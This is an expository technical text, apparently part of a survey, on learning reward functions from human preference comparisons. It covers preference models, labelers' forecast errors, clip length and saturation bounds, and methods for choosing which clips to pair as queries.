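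Real estimates contain errors, which can do serious damage in tasks where the agent's actions decide when the episode ends. Suppose the learned numbers are all too high by 1.5. A step towards the dock then earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5, so the robot gains 1 each time it steps away and back, and it can do this forever without docking. Any shared error above 1 has the same effect here, and comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal a constant error. An error in the other direction lowers the reward for every step and may teach a robot to end the episode as soon as possible, even by falling down the stairs. Knox and colleagues (2024) found that the damage depends on whether the agent can earn reward by going round in a loop.

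As a simple remedy, they also propose treating the learned numbers as advantages and choosing the action with the highest number in each state. Adding a constant to all the numbers doesn't change which is highest. Alternatively, the system can subtract the highest number in each state from all the others, so that the best action has a reward of 0 again. In 90 small grid worlds with synthetic labels, the two methods produced equally good behaviour. The first takes less computation because it needs no further reinforcement learning.

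Neither remedy helps when the task changes. If someone moves the dock to the other side of the room, a reward of −1 per step until docking is still correct, but a robot following the learned advantages would keep going to the old location.

The paper applies the same reasoning to language models. Developers usually train them on comparisons of single replies, then treat the learned score as a reward and ignore later turns, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward in a longer conversation, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the effects of a reply on what follows.

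### Labelers who are wrong about the future

The regret model assumes that labelers can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour, which is doubtful in many tasks where people want a machine's help. A beginner who watches two clips of chess may not know which side is winning. Assmus and colleagues object that people can't meaningfully estimate regret if they don't know the optimal policy. Their own model only requires labelers to extrapolate from what they have just seen. This is less demanding, but labelers can still be wrong about what a robot will do next, so the model allows for a bounded error in the forecast. Assmus and colleagues cite the 2022 study as evidence that people care about the end of a clip.

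Marklund and Van Roy consider mistaken beliefs more directly. They describe a grid in which a robot should reach some treasure quickly. One labeler wrongly believes the robot would reappear on the right if it left the grid on the left, and so prefers a clip in which it heads left. If a system interprets this choice as based on regret and uses a correct model of the grid, it can explain the choice only as a preference for the robot to be on the left. It would then add a large reward there, although the labeler only cared about the treasure.

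Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, is the partial return plus the value that the labeler assigns to the final state, whether or not that value is accurate:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The learner fits the reward $r$ and the value $V$ together. It can distinguish them because a state affects the score through $r$ when the robot passes through it, and through $V$ when the clip ends there. The labeler's false belief about the left edge goes into $V$. The learner then discards $V$, keeps $r$, and uses its own knowledge of the grid to find a good route.

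Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if the labeler's preferences over endless futures follow some reward function and the labeler compares clips by imagining how each one would continue, using the same model of the world for both. In that model, the effects of a clip must also fade in the long run. The theorem does not establish how many labels a learner needs.

Their simulation suggests that the learner may need many comparisons. They programmed two artificial labelers with the same goal, for a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid, but gave one the false assumption that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The learner recovered the same reward from both sets of choices, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to a tenth of the range between the lowest and highest reward. At four seconds per comparison, that would take a person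 almost 17 hours, for a reward that is 1 on one square and 0 on the other 24. The researchers made the problem harder by removing pairs that ended on the same square. When all clips ended on the same square, the values cancelled out and learning was faster.

The artificial labelers followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the simulation can't show that people do. The delivery study gives some reason to doubt it, because people there gave some weight to the start of the clip, which has no weight in this model. Even if people judge by partial return, a learner that fits the bootstrapped return can still recover the right reward by setting $V$ to 0 everywhere. A learner that fits partial returns can't make a similar adjustment if people judge by bootstrapped return.

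*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model but with the optimal value of the final state, which brings back the assumption that labelers know how well things could go.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Another approach is to leave nothing outside the clip. Suppose that two complete trajectories start in the same state, run until the task is over and contain no random events. Nothing can happen after the end, so both end values are 0, and the start values are equal. What remains of the regret formula is

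$$\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A = R_A - R_B$$

Regret and partial return predict the same choices between whole trajectories. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories to avoid part of the problem.

The partial return and regret models can predict different choices even when people compare whole trajectories. If one robot starts 12 steps from the dock and gets there in 12, while another starts 3 steps away and takes 5, their returns are −12 and −5. The partial return model therefore predicts that people will almost always choose the second robot. Their regrets are 0 and 2, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first with a probability of 0.88. Random events can also make the predictions differ, because a whole trajectory can succeed through luck.

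Complete trajectories also take longer to watch. Assmus and colleagues give the example of autonomous driving, where a trajectory can last for hours. Comparing whole trajectories is therefore most attractive for short tasks in which every episode starts from a similar position.

### Steering labelers towards a model

Researchers can also try to change how people judge instead of changing the formula. One reason to steer people towards regret is that the resulting labels can be more informative than labels based on partial return. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10. A labeler who judges by partial return and never makes a mistake will prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so these labels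 can't be used to tell whether the gamble is worth taking. A labeler who judges by regret will prefer the gamble exactly when it is worth taking, even when shown a clip of it going wrong. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, labels based on regret always identify the best policies.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports five experiments on whether people can learn to judge in a way researchers choose. Each first taught people the reward of a grid game, then compared a group that received some kind of guidance with a control group.

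In the first experiment, the screen showed either each clip's partial return or its regret, with no instruction to use it. This would be impossible in practice because it requires knowing the reward in advance. In the second, people learned to calculate one of these scores and practised with feedback. The third used the same training but tested people on a different game, with a spaceship instead of a van. The last two changed only the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return question was which path had better immediate outcomes, and the regret question was which path reflected better decision-making.

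The final experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Entering one was a good decision far from the destination and a bad one nearby, though a bad decision could turn out well by luck. The experiment therefore included a third target, the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus the end value minus the start value. Unlike regret, this measure is higher when the outcome is lucky.

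| Guidance | Target | People per group (guided/control) | Choices significantly closer to target? | Better learned rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43/42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes | Yes |
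| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 9/9 | No | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | No | Yes |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | No | Mixed |

Displaying the score and training people in the same game had the clearest effects on their choices. Changing the question takes almost no effort, but its effect was small and not always the intended one. In the tunnel game, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to expected return, but it moved people's choices significantly closer to regret.

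The groups of nine or ten people are very small. The significance tests also compared individual answers, and dozens of answers from one person provide less evidence than the same number from different people. The researchers judged the last column by looking at performance curves, without a statistical test.

Getting people to follow a preference model more closely didn't guarantee a better result. People who had learned to judge by partial return did so, but the rewards learned from their answers were worse than those learned from the control group's answers. The researchers blame the inherent ambiguity of partial returns. Even labels that fit this model perfectly can leave the penalty for each step undetermined.

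Regret training probably failed to carry over to the new game because it was too demanding. People had to learn a fairly difficult calculation and then a new set of rules, and they reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's choices in the spaceship game already fitted the regret model better than the choices of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model. The untrained people's result agrees with the 2022 result and comes from a second game, but several of the same researchers ran both studies, and both used simple grids with rules that people had just learned.

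## How long should clips be for the learner?

Even a labeler who never tires or loses track gives only one answer per comparison, whether the clips last five steps or five hundred. To find the clip length that teaches a learner most, theorists assume that the labels follow a known rule exactly, so that they can study the statistics without the effects of human confusion and boredom.

### Saturation

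Suppose one robot earns 0.1 more reward per step than another. Over 10 steps its lead is 1, and a labeler who follows the Bradley-Terry model picks it 73% of the time. Over 50 steps the lead is 5, and the labeler picks it 99.3% of the time. Over 100 steps the lead is 10, and the labeler picks the worse robot only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

The 100-step labels rank the two robots almost perfectly, but they give very little information about the size of the gap. If the better robot's advantage were 0.2 per step, the labeler would still pick it practically every time. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so once a lead is large, making it larger barely changes the labels. This effect, called saturation, matters because policies have to make trade-offs. A learner may infer from the labels that falling is worse than not falling and that slow is worse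 than fast, but not whether running is worth a 5% risk of a fall.

Very short clips have the opposite problem. After one step the lead is only 0.1 and the labeler picks the better robot 52.5% of the time, so it takes well over a thousand labels to be reasonably sure that the robots differ. Knox and colleagues prove that if labelers judge by partial return, even unlimited comparisons of one-step clips don't always identify the best policies. For instance, these comparisons can't be used to work out how much labelers discount later rewards, because a one-step clip has no later rewards. This limit doesn't apply when labelers judge by regret.

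What counts as a large lead depends on how noisy the labeler is. The formula has no separate parameter for how careful the labeler is, so a labeler who makes fewer mistakes looks the same as one with larger rewards, and their labels saturate at shorter clip lengths. In the extreme case, a scripted teacher that always picks the larger reward sum, the labels give only a ranking at any clip length, so the calculations below don't apply.

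### Rating an episode in pieces

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, worked out how much saturation can cost a learner. Their labeler rates single clips and doesn't compare pairs. An episode of $H$ steps is cut into $m$ clips of equal length, and each clip gets a thumbs up with a probability equal to the logistic function of its total reward. The reward for a step lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. They measure cumulative regret, which here means the reward that the learner loses over all its training episodes because it doesn't yet act optimally. (The regret of a clip, by contrast, describes the behaviour that a labeler is judging.)

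Their algorithm fits a reward to all the ratings so far, adds random noise that is larger where the ratings leave more doubt, finds the best policy for the noisy reward, and plays one episode with it. The noise makes the learner try behaviour that might turn out to be good. Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on its cumulative regret that contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

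The total reward of a clip can be as large as $x = H r_{\max}/m$. There, the slope of the logistic curve is $1/(e^x + e^{-x} + 2)$, which is close to $e^{-x}$ when $x$ is large. The number of ratings needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to the slope, so it grows as $e^x$. Statistical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings, so with a fixed number of ratings the error grows as $e^{x/2}$, which is the factor above.

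The table gives its size for an episode of 100 steps with $r_{\max} = 0.1$.

| Clips per episode | Steps per clip | Largest total reward | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 148 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 |

Ten clips already remove nearly all of the penalty.

A better algorithm couldn't avoid this problem either, at least in the worst case. Du and colleagues construct a task in which the right first action leads to a reward of $r_{\max}$ at every later step, and any wrong one leads to slightly less. With the numbers above, suppose a good episode earns 10 and a bad one 9. A labeler who rates whole episodes gives a thumbs down to about 1 in 22,000 good ones and 1 in 8,100 bad ones. Almost every rating is a thumbs up, so the learner gets almost no information about which first action is right. With clips of 10 steps, the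 totals are 1 and 0.9, and the labeler gives a thumbs up to 73% of the good clips and 71% of the bad ones. The difference is still small, but a learner can detect it with enough ratings.

Comparisons would handle this task much better. If the labeler sees the good and the bad episode side by side, the difference between them is 1 and the labeler prefers the good one 73% of the time. Reward that both clips share cancels out in a comparison, whereas in a rating it pushes the total towards the flat part of the curve. Comparisons therefore saturate only when the clips differ a lot, but the problem can then be worse than with ratings, since the difference can reach $2Hr_{\max}/m$. The numbers in the table apply only to ratings, although the same mechanism affects comparisons.

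More clips also mean more labels. The labeler sees all 100 steps of every episode in each row of the table, but gives one answer in the first row and a hundred in the last. The lower bound that Du and colleagues prove helps to separate these effects. Over $K$ episodes, in a task with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the cumulative regret of any algorithm can be at least proportional to

$$\exp\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - c_0\right)\frac{H r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{|S||A|\,mK}$$

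where $c_0$ can be as small as we like if $K$ is large enough. The exponential shrinks as $m$ grows, but $\sqrt{m}$ rises. If we ignore $c_0$ and hold the number of episodes fixed, the product is smallest at $m = H r_{\max}$, or ten clips of 10 steps in the example. If we hold the number of ratings fixed instead, more clips per episode mean fewer episodes. The average loss per episode is then smallest at half as many clips, five of 20 steps each. So the best clip is about twice as long when labels are scarce as when footage is scarce. But these are the lengths at which a worst-case bound is lowest, and real learners may do best at others.

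Du and colleagues tested the theory on a small task with 9 states and 5 actions. Episodes had 100 steps, $r_{\max}$ was 0.5, and the algorithm played 30,000 episodes in each of 20 runs. Regret fell rapidly as the number of clips rose from 1 to 100. At this $r_{\max}$, the exponential factor for whole episodes is about 72 billion. Regret in this task can't exceed 100 per episode, or 3 million in total, so no learner can do as badly as that factor suggests. In practice, the factor means that ratings of whole episodes are useless.

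### If the labeler gave a number

By contrast, Du and colleagues found that the number of clips hardly matters when the learner receives each clip's total reward as a noisy number. They proved matching upper and lower bounds, and the number of clips appears only inside a logarithm in the upper bound. In experiments on an even smaller task, regret was almost the same for a few clips as for one, and slightly lower for many.

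In this model each step adds its own random noise, so a 100-step total has ten times the noise variance of a 10-step total. Splitting a 100-step episode into ten clips gives the learner ten readings, each more precise than a single reading of the whole episode. But when the learner adds them up to judge the episode, their noise adds up too, and the total is as noisy as the single reading. The heavy penalty for long clips therefore comes from reducing a long stretch of behaviour to a yes or no, while length alone does little harm.

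It would be risky to conclude that people should score whole episodes. When a person gives marks out of ten, the error in their mark for a clip a tenth as long probably doesn't have a tenth of the variance. If every mark were equally noisy regardless of clip length, splitting an episode into more clips would make the estimate of its total worse.

### Large state spaces and unequal clips

The 2025 theory treats each combination of state and action as a separate entry in a table, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, describe each state and action by $d$ known features, such as speed or distance to the dock, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner then has to find $d$ weights instead of a number for every entry. The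 factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$ appears again, both in the upper bound and in a lower bound proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right) d\sqrt{Km}$$

For numerical totals, the regret again depends on the number of clips only through logarithms. The same holds when the learner must also find out how its actions change the state, although this adds further terms to the regret.

Their experiments used 30 states, 6 actions, 24-step episodes and $r_{\max} = 0.1$. With yes-or-no ratings, regret fell substantially as the number of clips rose from 1 to 24. If the lower-bound formula described actual performance, two or three clips would have been best, though the formula strictly applies only when $r_{\max}$ is at least 0.5. The mismatch is a reason not to choose clip length by optimising a worst-case bound.

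Liu and colleagues also let the learner cut each episode into clips of different lengths, even after seeing what happened in it. A clip of $\ell$ steps contributes

$$e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}}$$

to a sum under a square root in their upper bound. With $r_{\max} = 0.1$, cutting 100 steps into two clips of 50 makes this sum about 301. Cutting them into clips of 90 and 10 makes it about 8,110, nearly all of it from the long clip, and the square root makes that part of the bound about five times as large. For any given number of clips, equal lengths give the lowest value. In experiments with four and six clips per episode, equal lengths also led to the smallest regret, and a very long clip did the most damage.

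It is not yet known whether equal clips are best in principle. Liu and colleagues say that the preference for equal clips may come from their method of proof, and that a better algorithm might gain from cutting at well-chosen points. One reason to think so is that the bound depends on a clip's length multiplied by the largest possible reward. A 50-step stretch in which the robot stands still and earns almost nothing wouldn't saturate a rating, but the bound gives it the same penalty as 50 steps of continuous success. A person would presumably also rather rate a complete turn at a junction than two halves of it.

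Comparing equally long clips can't reveal whether an average step is good or bad, whereas a thumbs up or down can, because it rates a clip against a fixed zero point. Knox and colleagues made some of their unequal pairs by taking a clip that reached the end of the game and starting it one or two steps later, so that the two clips differed in how many moves the van still had to make.

### A bound with a forecasting labeler

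In the work on saturation, a clip's label depends only on what happens in the clip. Assmus and colleagues consider clip length for labelers who also include in their score a forecast of what happens after the clip, which may be wrong by up to $\nu$. Long clips then have an advantage because more of the score comes from what the labeler saw than it would with short clips.

Suppose that the labeler has time to view $N$ steps in total, enough for $N/2L$ pairs of clips of $L$ steps. The learner uses the scores to estimate how good its current policy is. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the error of this estimate is no greater than

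$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The square-root term is the sampling error. With rewards between 0 and 1, a clip's score, including the forecast, lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ at any length. The learner averages these scores, and longer clips give it fewer of them, so the error grows with $\sqrt{L}$. The other term is the labeler's error in forecasting the future. It shrinks as clips get longer because the forecast starts $L-1$ steps later and is discounted by $\gamma$ at each step.

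The next table uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so that scores run from 0 to 100, with $\nu = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Clip length | Sampling error, N = 100,000 | Forecast error | Total, N = 100,000 | Total, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 25.1 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| 230 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 31.1 |
| 500 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 13.7 | 43.1 |

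With a budget of 100,000 steps, the bound is lowest for clips of about 230 steps. With 10,000 steps it is lowest for single steps, because longer clips would leave the learner with too few of them, and it does better to rely on the forecasts. With a million steps the best length is about 370. A larger budget favours longer clips because more footage reduces the sampling error but not the error from a labeler who is consistently wrong about the future.

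The bound assumes that $\nu$ is the same at every length. But someone who sees a single frame of a robot in mid-stride has little to base a forecast on, and would probably make larger mistakes than someone who has watched it walk for five seconds. This would make very short clips worse than they appear in the table, particularly in the last column.

A more serious limitation is that the proof averages the scores themselves, as if the labeler reported them as numbers. This leaves out the randomness of yes-or-no answers, and with it saturation. If the rewards of two 230-step clips differed by 0.05 per step, their totals would differ by about 4.5 after discounting, and the labeler would pick the better clip 99% of the time. Long clips therefore have a drawback that the bound doesn't include. Du and colleagues' theory similarly leaves out the drawback of short clips when labelers guess the future,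 and no result in either line of work covers both.

### Tests with simulated labels

Assmus and colleagues tested their prediction on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They varied the clip length from 5 to 40 steps and the viewing budget from one sixteenth to twice the standard amount, and ran their algorithm, SP3O, with 4,000 random seeds. The best clip length rose with each increase in budget across the six levels, as the bound predicts.

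The labels had no systematic errors about the future, because a script took the forecast from the rewards that the robot went on to collect in the same episode. These rewards can be unusually high or low by chance, but chance errors shrink when a learner averages over many clips, unlike the consistent errors that the bound allows for. The rise in the best length may therefore have another cause. For example, SP3O multiplies together one ratio of action probabilities for every step of a clip, which makes its estimates noisier for long clips regardless of the labels. A larger budget would reduce this noise too and make longer clips practical.

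Their main experiment compared SP3O, with clips of 5, 20 and 50 steps, against three algorithms that learn from comparisons of whole trajectories: Online DPO, P3O and ZPG. Each algorithm trained three simulated robots for 100 rounds, sampling 10 trajectories per round, with 100 seeds for each setting. The table shows how the average reward per step changed as episodes became longer.

| Robot | SP3O | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
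|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Rose | Rose | Flat | Fell |
| HalfCheetah | Flat | Fell | Flat | Fell |
| Swimmer | Rose | Fell | Fell | Fell |

At the longest episodes, at least one of SP3O's three clip lengths beat every whole-trajectory method on each robot. This criterion is fairly generous to SP3O because it uses the best of three results for SP3O and a single result for each other method. The algorithms also differ in ways besides the length of what they compare.

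Saturation can't explain why the other methods did worse on long episodes, because the script was designed to keep saturation from increasing with episode length. Before applying the logistic function, the script multiplied differences between whole trajectories by $10/H$, so a given difference in average reward produced the same choice probability at any episode length. For clips it used a fixed multiplier, 0.1 for two of the robots and 0.01 for Swimmer. People wouldn't necessarily become less sensitive in this way as episodes grow longer, so whole trajectories might do even worse with their yes-or-no answers.

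In other respects the comparison favoured clips. SP3O's pairs contained as many steps in total as those of Online DPO and P3O, and more than those of ZPG, which compared only 25 pairs of trajectories per round. The script also used the rest of the episode to judge a clip, so it could "forecast" far better than a person who had seen only those 5 or 50 steps. For the same number of steps, SP3O also received many more labels. With 1,000-step episodes, Online DPO and P3O had 45 pairs per round, while SP3O with 20-step clips had 2,250. The script answered 50 times for each of these pairs so that SP3O could estimate a probability, which makes 112,500 answers per round. Even with 50 answers per pair, some saturation remains. If 49 of the 50 favour one clip, the inferred difference is about 3.9, and if all 50 do, the formula gives infinity. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the need for extensive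 feedback throughout training restricts the method to settings where labels are easy to get.

They also tried the approach on text, training GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model released in 2021, to continue prompts in less toxic language. In each round, the model wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. Online DPO and P3O compared complete continuations, while SP3O split them into sentences and paired the sentences at random, even across prompts. A separate toxicity classifier supplied the preferences.

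With continuations of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), SP3O achieved lower toxicity than Online DPO for the same amount of drift from the original model, and did about as well as P3O. As the limit rose to 128 and then 256 tokens, SP3O needed fewer rounds to reduce toxicity and the other two needed more. The balance between toxicity and drift stayed similar for all three, so SP3O gained speed rather than a better final model. Longer continuations contain more sentences, which gave SP3O more pairs from the same amount of text. Toxicity suits short clips unusually well, because a reader can usually recognise an insult without knowing what comes next. Sentence-level labels might not work as well for judging whether an argument holds together.

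### Labels, steps or labeling time

These results seem to disagree. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model learned much less from single steps than from clips, while in Du and colleagues' experiments regret fell as clips got shorter, down to single steps. But Christiano and colleagues fixed the number of labels, so shorter clips meant less footage, whereas Du and colleagues fixed the number of episodes, so shorter clips meant more labels. The SP3O experiments also fixed the number of steps the labeler viewed.

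We can use the two robots from the start of this section to see how much this matters. If the better one gains $g$ per step, its lead after $L$ steps is $gL$, and the labeler picks it with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-gL})$. Statisticians measure how precisely labels determine $g$ by their Fisher information. For one label this is

$$I = L^2 P(1-P)$$

The $L^2$ is there because a longer clip magnifies the gap, and $P(1-P)$ is the slope of the logistic curve, which approaches zero as the curve saturates. The table shows what it takes to estimate a gap of 0.1 with a given precision at each clip length, with each column relative to its own best length. Labeling time assumes ten steps per second and, as in the earlier illustration, 2.5 seconds per comparison plus the duration of the clip.

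| Clip length | Better clip chosen | Labels needed | Steps viewed | Labeling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 180 | 9.0 | 97 |
| 5 | 62% | 7.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 73% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 82% | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 24 | 92% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 2.6 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 97 | 490 | 260 |

The best length is 24 steps if labels are scarce, 15 if footage is scarce, and 20 if the labeler's time is scarce. Any length from 10 to 24 needs at most about twice the minimum number of labels, amount of footage or labeler time. Extreme lengths need much more. Single steps, for example, need 180 times as many labels but only 9 times as much footage, so they will look far worse in an experiment that fixes the number of labels than in one that fixes the number of steps.

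For human labelers, time is usually the right thing to hold constant, but neither the theory nor the experiments with SP3O do so. Holding it constant could change the comparison with whole trajectories. In the same illustration, suppose that HalfCheetah runs at 20 steps per second and that a person answers once per pair. The 45 pairs of whole trajectories in a round would take about 39 minutes, and the 2,250 pairs of 20-step clips about 131 minutes, although both contain 90,000 steps. Clips of 5 steps would take almost seven hours. To justify the extra time, the learner would have to learn several times as much per round from the short clips.

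More labels may not help much once a learner has enough of them. Knox and colleagues generated 100 versions of their delivery game and trained learners on synthetic labels. Each learner assumed the same preference model that had produced its labels.

| Labels | Near-optimal policies, partial return | Near-optimal policies, regret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 | 51 |
| 30 | 73 | 83 |
| 300 | 86 | 97 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 96 |

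Going from 3 to 300 labels nearly doubled the number of successes with regret, and another 2,700 labels added none. In a task this simple, a designer who already has hundreds of labels gains little by shortening clips to collect more labels.

The best lengths in the Fisher information table depend on the gap of 0.1 per step between the robots. If the gap were only 0.02 per step, they would be about 120 steps for labels, 77 for footage and 87 for time. Saturation also happens fastest when the gap is steady. When each robot is ahead for part of the clip, their leads partly cancel and longer clips stay informative. Early in training, a few steps can be enough because one clip may show a fall and the other a walk. Two clips from a nearly finished policy may need to be much longer before the labeler's choice is better than a guess.

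## Which clips should be paired for comparison?

Even at a fixed clip length, there are far more possible comparisons than anyone could answer. A trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 951 different 50-step clips, so a hundred such trajectories yield about 4.5 billion pairs. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), each learner could query 60 pairs from a pool of 150,000. A designer has to decide which trajectories to draw from, where to cut them, and which clips to pair.

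### Which trajectories to draw from

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, but more often at the start. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The rate of comparisons then fell gradually, reaching half its initial level after the policy had taken two million steps. The early labels give the reward model a reasonable start, and the later ones cover states that only a better policy reaches. On Atari, the reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour had enough weight.

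Human contractors worked at an uneven pace instead of keeping to this schedule, which can concentrate the labels in a narrow range of situations. Christiano and colleagues attribute the erratic progress on Hopper to one contractor's irregular hours.

Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer, which can hold behaviour from much earlier in training. If queries use clips from the whole buffer, a labeler may spend time comparing two kinds of fall that no longer happen under the current policy. The answers make the reward model more accurate, but only in states the policy no longer visits. This problem is known as query-policy misalignment, and a 2023 method called QPA addresses it by drawing clips only from recent experience.

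In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran QPA as a baseline on six simulated robot-arm tasks. After a million steps, it succeeded in 53% of attempts on average, the same as PEBBLE. It did much better than PEBBLE at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). QPA also changes which experience the policy trains on, so these figures don't isolate the effect of choosing recent clips. Another drawback of recent clips is that if the policy keeps repeating a bad behaviour, they all show that behaviour and the labeler has no alternative to prefer.

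Sometimes there is no choice, because all the trajectories come from a fixed dataset. Zhou and Biyik used such a dataset, and their policies performed about as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. A fixed set of clips probably does less harm here than when the policy can reach states no labeler has seen, because algorithms for fixed datasets tend to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

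### Where to cut

The simplest method is to cut clips at random, but a random cut can fall in the middle of an event. Under the 2017 Atari instructions, contractors were to treat a clip as "definitely bad" if it might contain even one frame of the player dying, but as average play if it started just after the death, so moving the cut by one frame could change the label.

Random windows also miss rare events. In Atari games where points are infrequent, both clips in a pair often had zero reward, so the scripted teacher declared a tie. Christiano and colleagues report that ties never made up a large majority of the data and were still informative. The problem is worse for recordings of real robots, which are often labelled only by whether the whole attempt succeeded. For such data, Zhou and Biyik compared complete trajectories.

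Another option is to cut clips where events begin and end, so that each shows a whole grasp or turn. None of these studies compares such clips with random windows. Event-based clips should be easier to understand, but someone has to define the events, and the clips will differ in length, which gives the agent more time to collect reward in the longer ones.

Some algorithms shorten clips after labeling. SURF, a method for learning from fewer labels, shows the labeler 60-step clips, then trains on random excerpts of 45 to 55 steps with the same labels. A label may be wrong for an excerpt that leaves out the deciding moment, such as a robot dropping a cup in the last five steps. This is unlikely for steady running, and Mu and colleagues found that performance on a four-legged running task fell without SURF's additions, which include both the excerpts and labels made by the reward model.

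Some earlier work assumed that researchers could put a robot into any state, so that both clips could start from the same place. Christiano and colleagues didn't assume this, and their clips generally started from different states, which they admit makes people's answers harder to interpret. If one clip starts next to the dock and the other across the room, a labeler may prefer a clip for its better position or for its better walking. With a shared start, the start value in the regret formula cancels out, which removes this source of confusion. However, each query then compares only places that the robot can reach from one spot within a few seconds, so the learner can relate the rewards of distant places only through chains of comparisons.

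Randomly cut clips almost never show how an episode ends. Of the 951 possible 50-step clips in a 1,000-step trajectory, only one includes the last step, so 500 random pairs would contain about one such clip. Knox and colleagues had to add these clips deliberately in their delivery game, where learning from partial returns depended on them. Christiano and colleagues instead stopped episodes from varying in length. In their robotics tasks, a fall led to a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the reward model had to learn that penalty from comparisons. This avoids the need for special clips, but only in tasks that can sensibly continue after a failure.

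### Asking where reward models disagree

The remaining choice is which clips to pair. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several reward models gave conflicting predictions, a method called disagreement sampling:

1. They trained three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels. Where the labels settled a question, the three models tended to agree, and elsewhere they could differ.
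2. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they intended to show.
3. Each model predicted the probability that a person would prefer the first clip in each pair.
4. They kept the pairs for which the three predictions had the highest variance.

The table applies this to five invented pairs of clips of the walking robot. Its last column gives the information gain, another measure of how useful a query is.

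| Pair | Three predictions | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stride and a fall | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| Two nearly identical strides | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two slightly different turns | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.027 | 0.079 |
| A walk and a crawl | 0.65, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.174 |
| A short cluttered route and a long clear one | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.107 | 0.354 |

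The pair of routes scores much higher because the models make opposite predictions, so the answer will contradict at least one of them. The pair of nearly identical strides scores zero, even though nobody can predict the answer, because all three models give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred and neither answer would favour one model over another.

Disagreement sampling had mixed results. When Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random queries, performance improved on some tasks. A script supplied the labels in that experiment, so human confusion can't explain the result. Christiano and colleagues describe the method as a crude approximation and say it would be better to choose queries by the expected value of the information. The method also estimates variance from only three models, which is very few.

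### Information gain

Information gain measures how much a labeler's answer is expected to reveal about which reward model is right. If $M$ models give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with an average of $\bar p$, it equals

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which model was right, because labelers answer with some randomness. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the reward.

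Variance doesn't account for this randomness. In the table, the pair of turns has a slightly higher variance than the walk and the crawl, but less than half the information gain. Two models give a probability close to 1 that people prefer the walk, so a vote for the crawl would be strong evidence against them. For the two turns, every model predicts fairly random answers, so a single answer can't be strong evidence against any of them.

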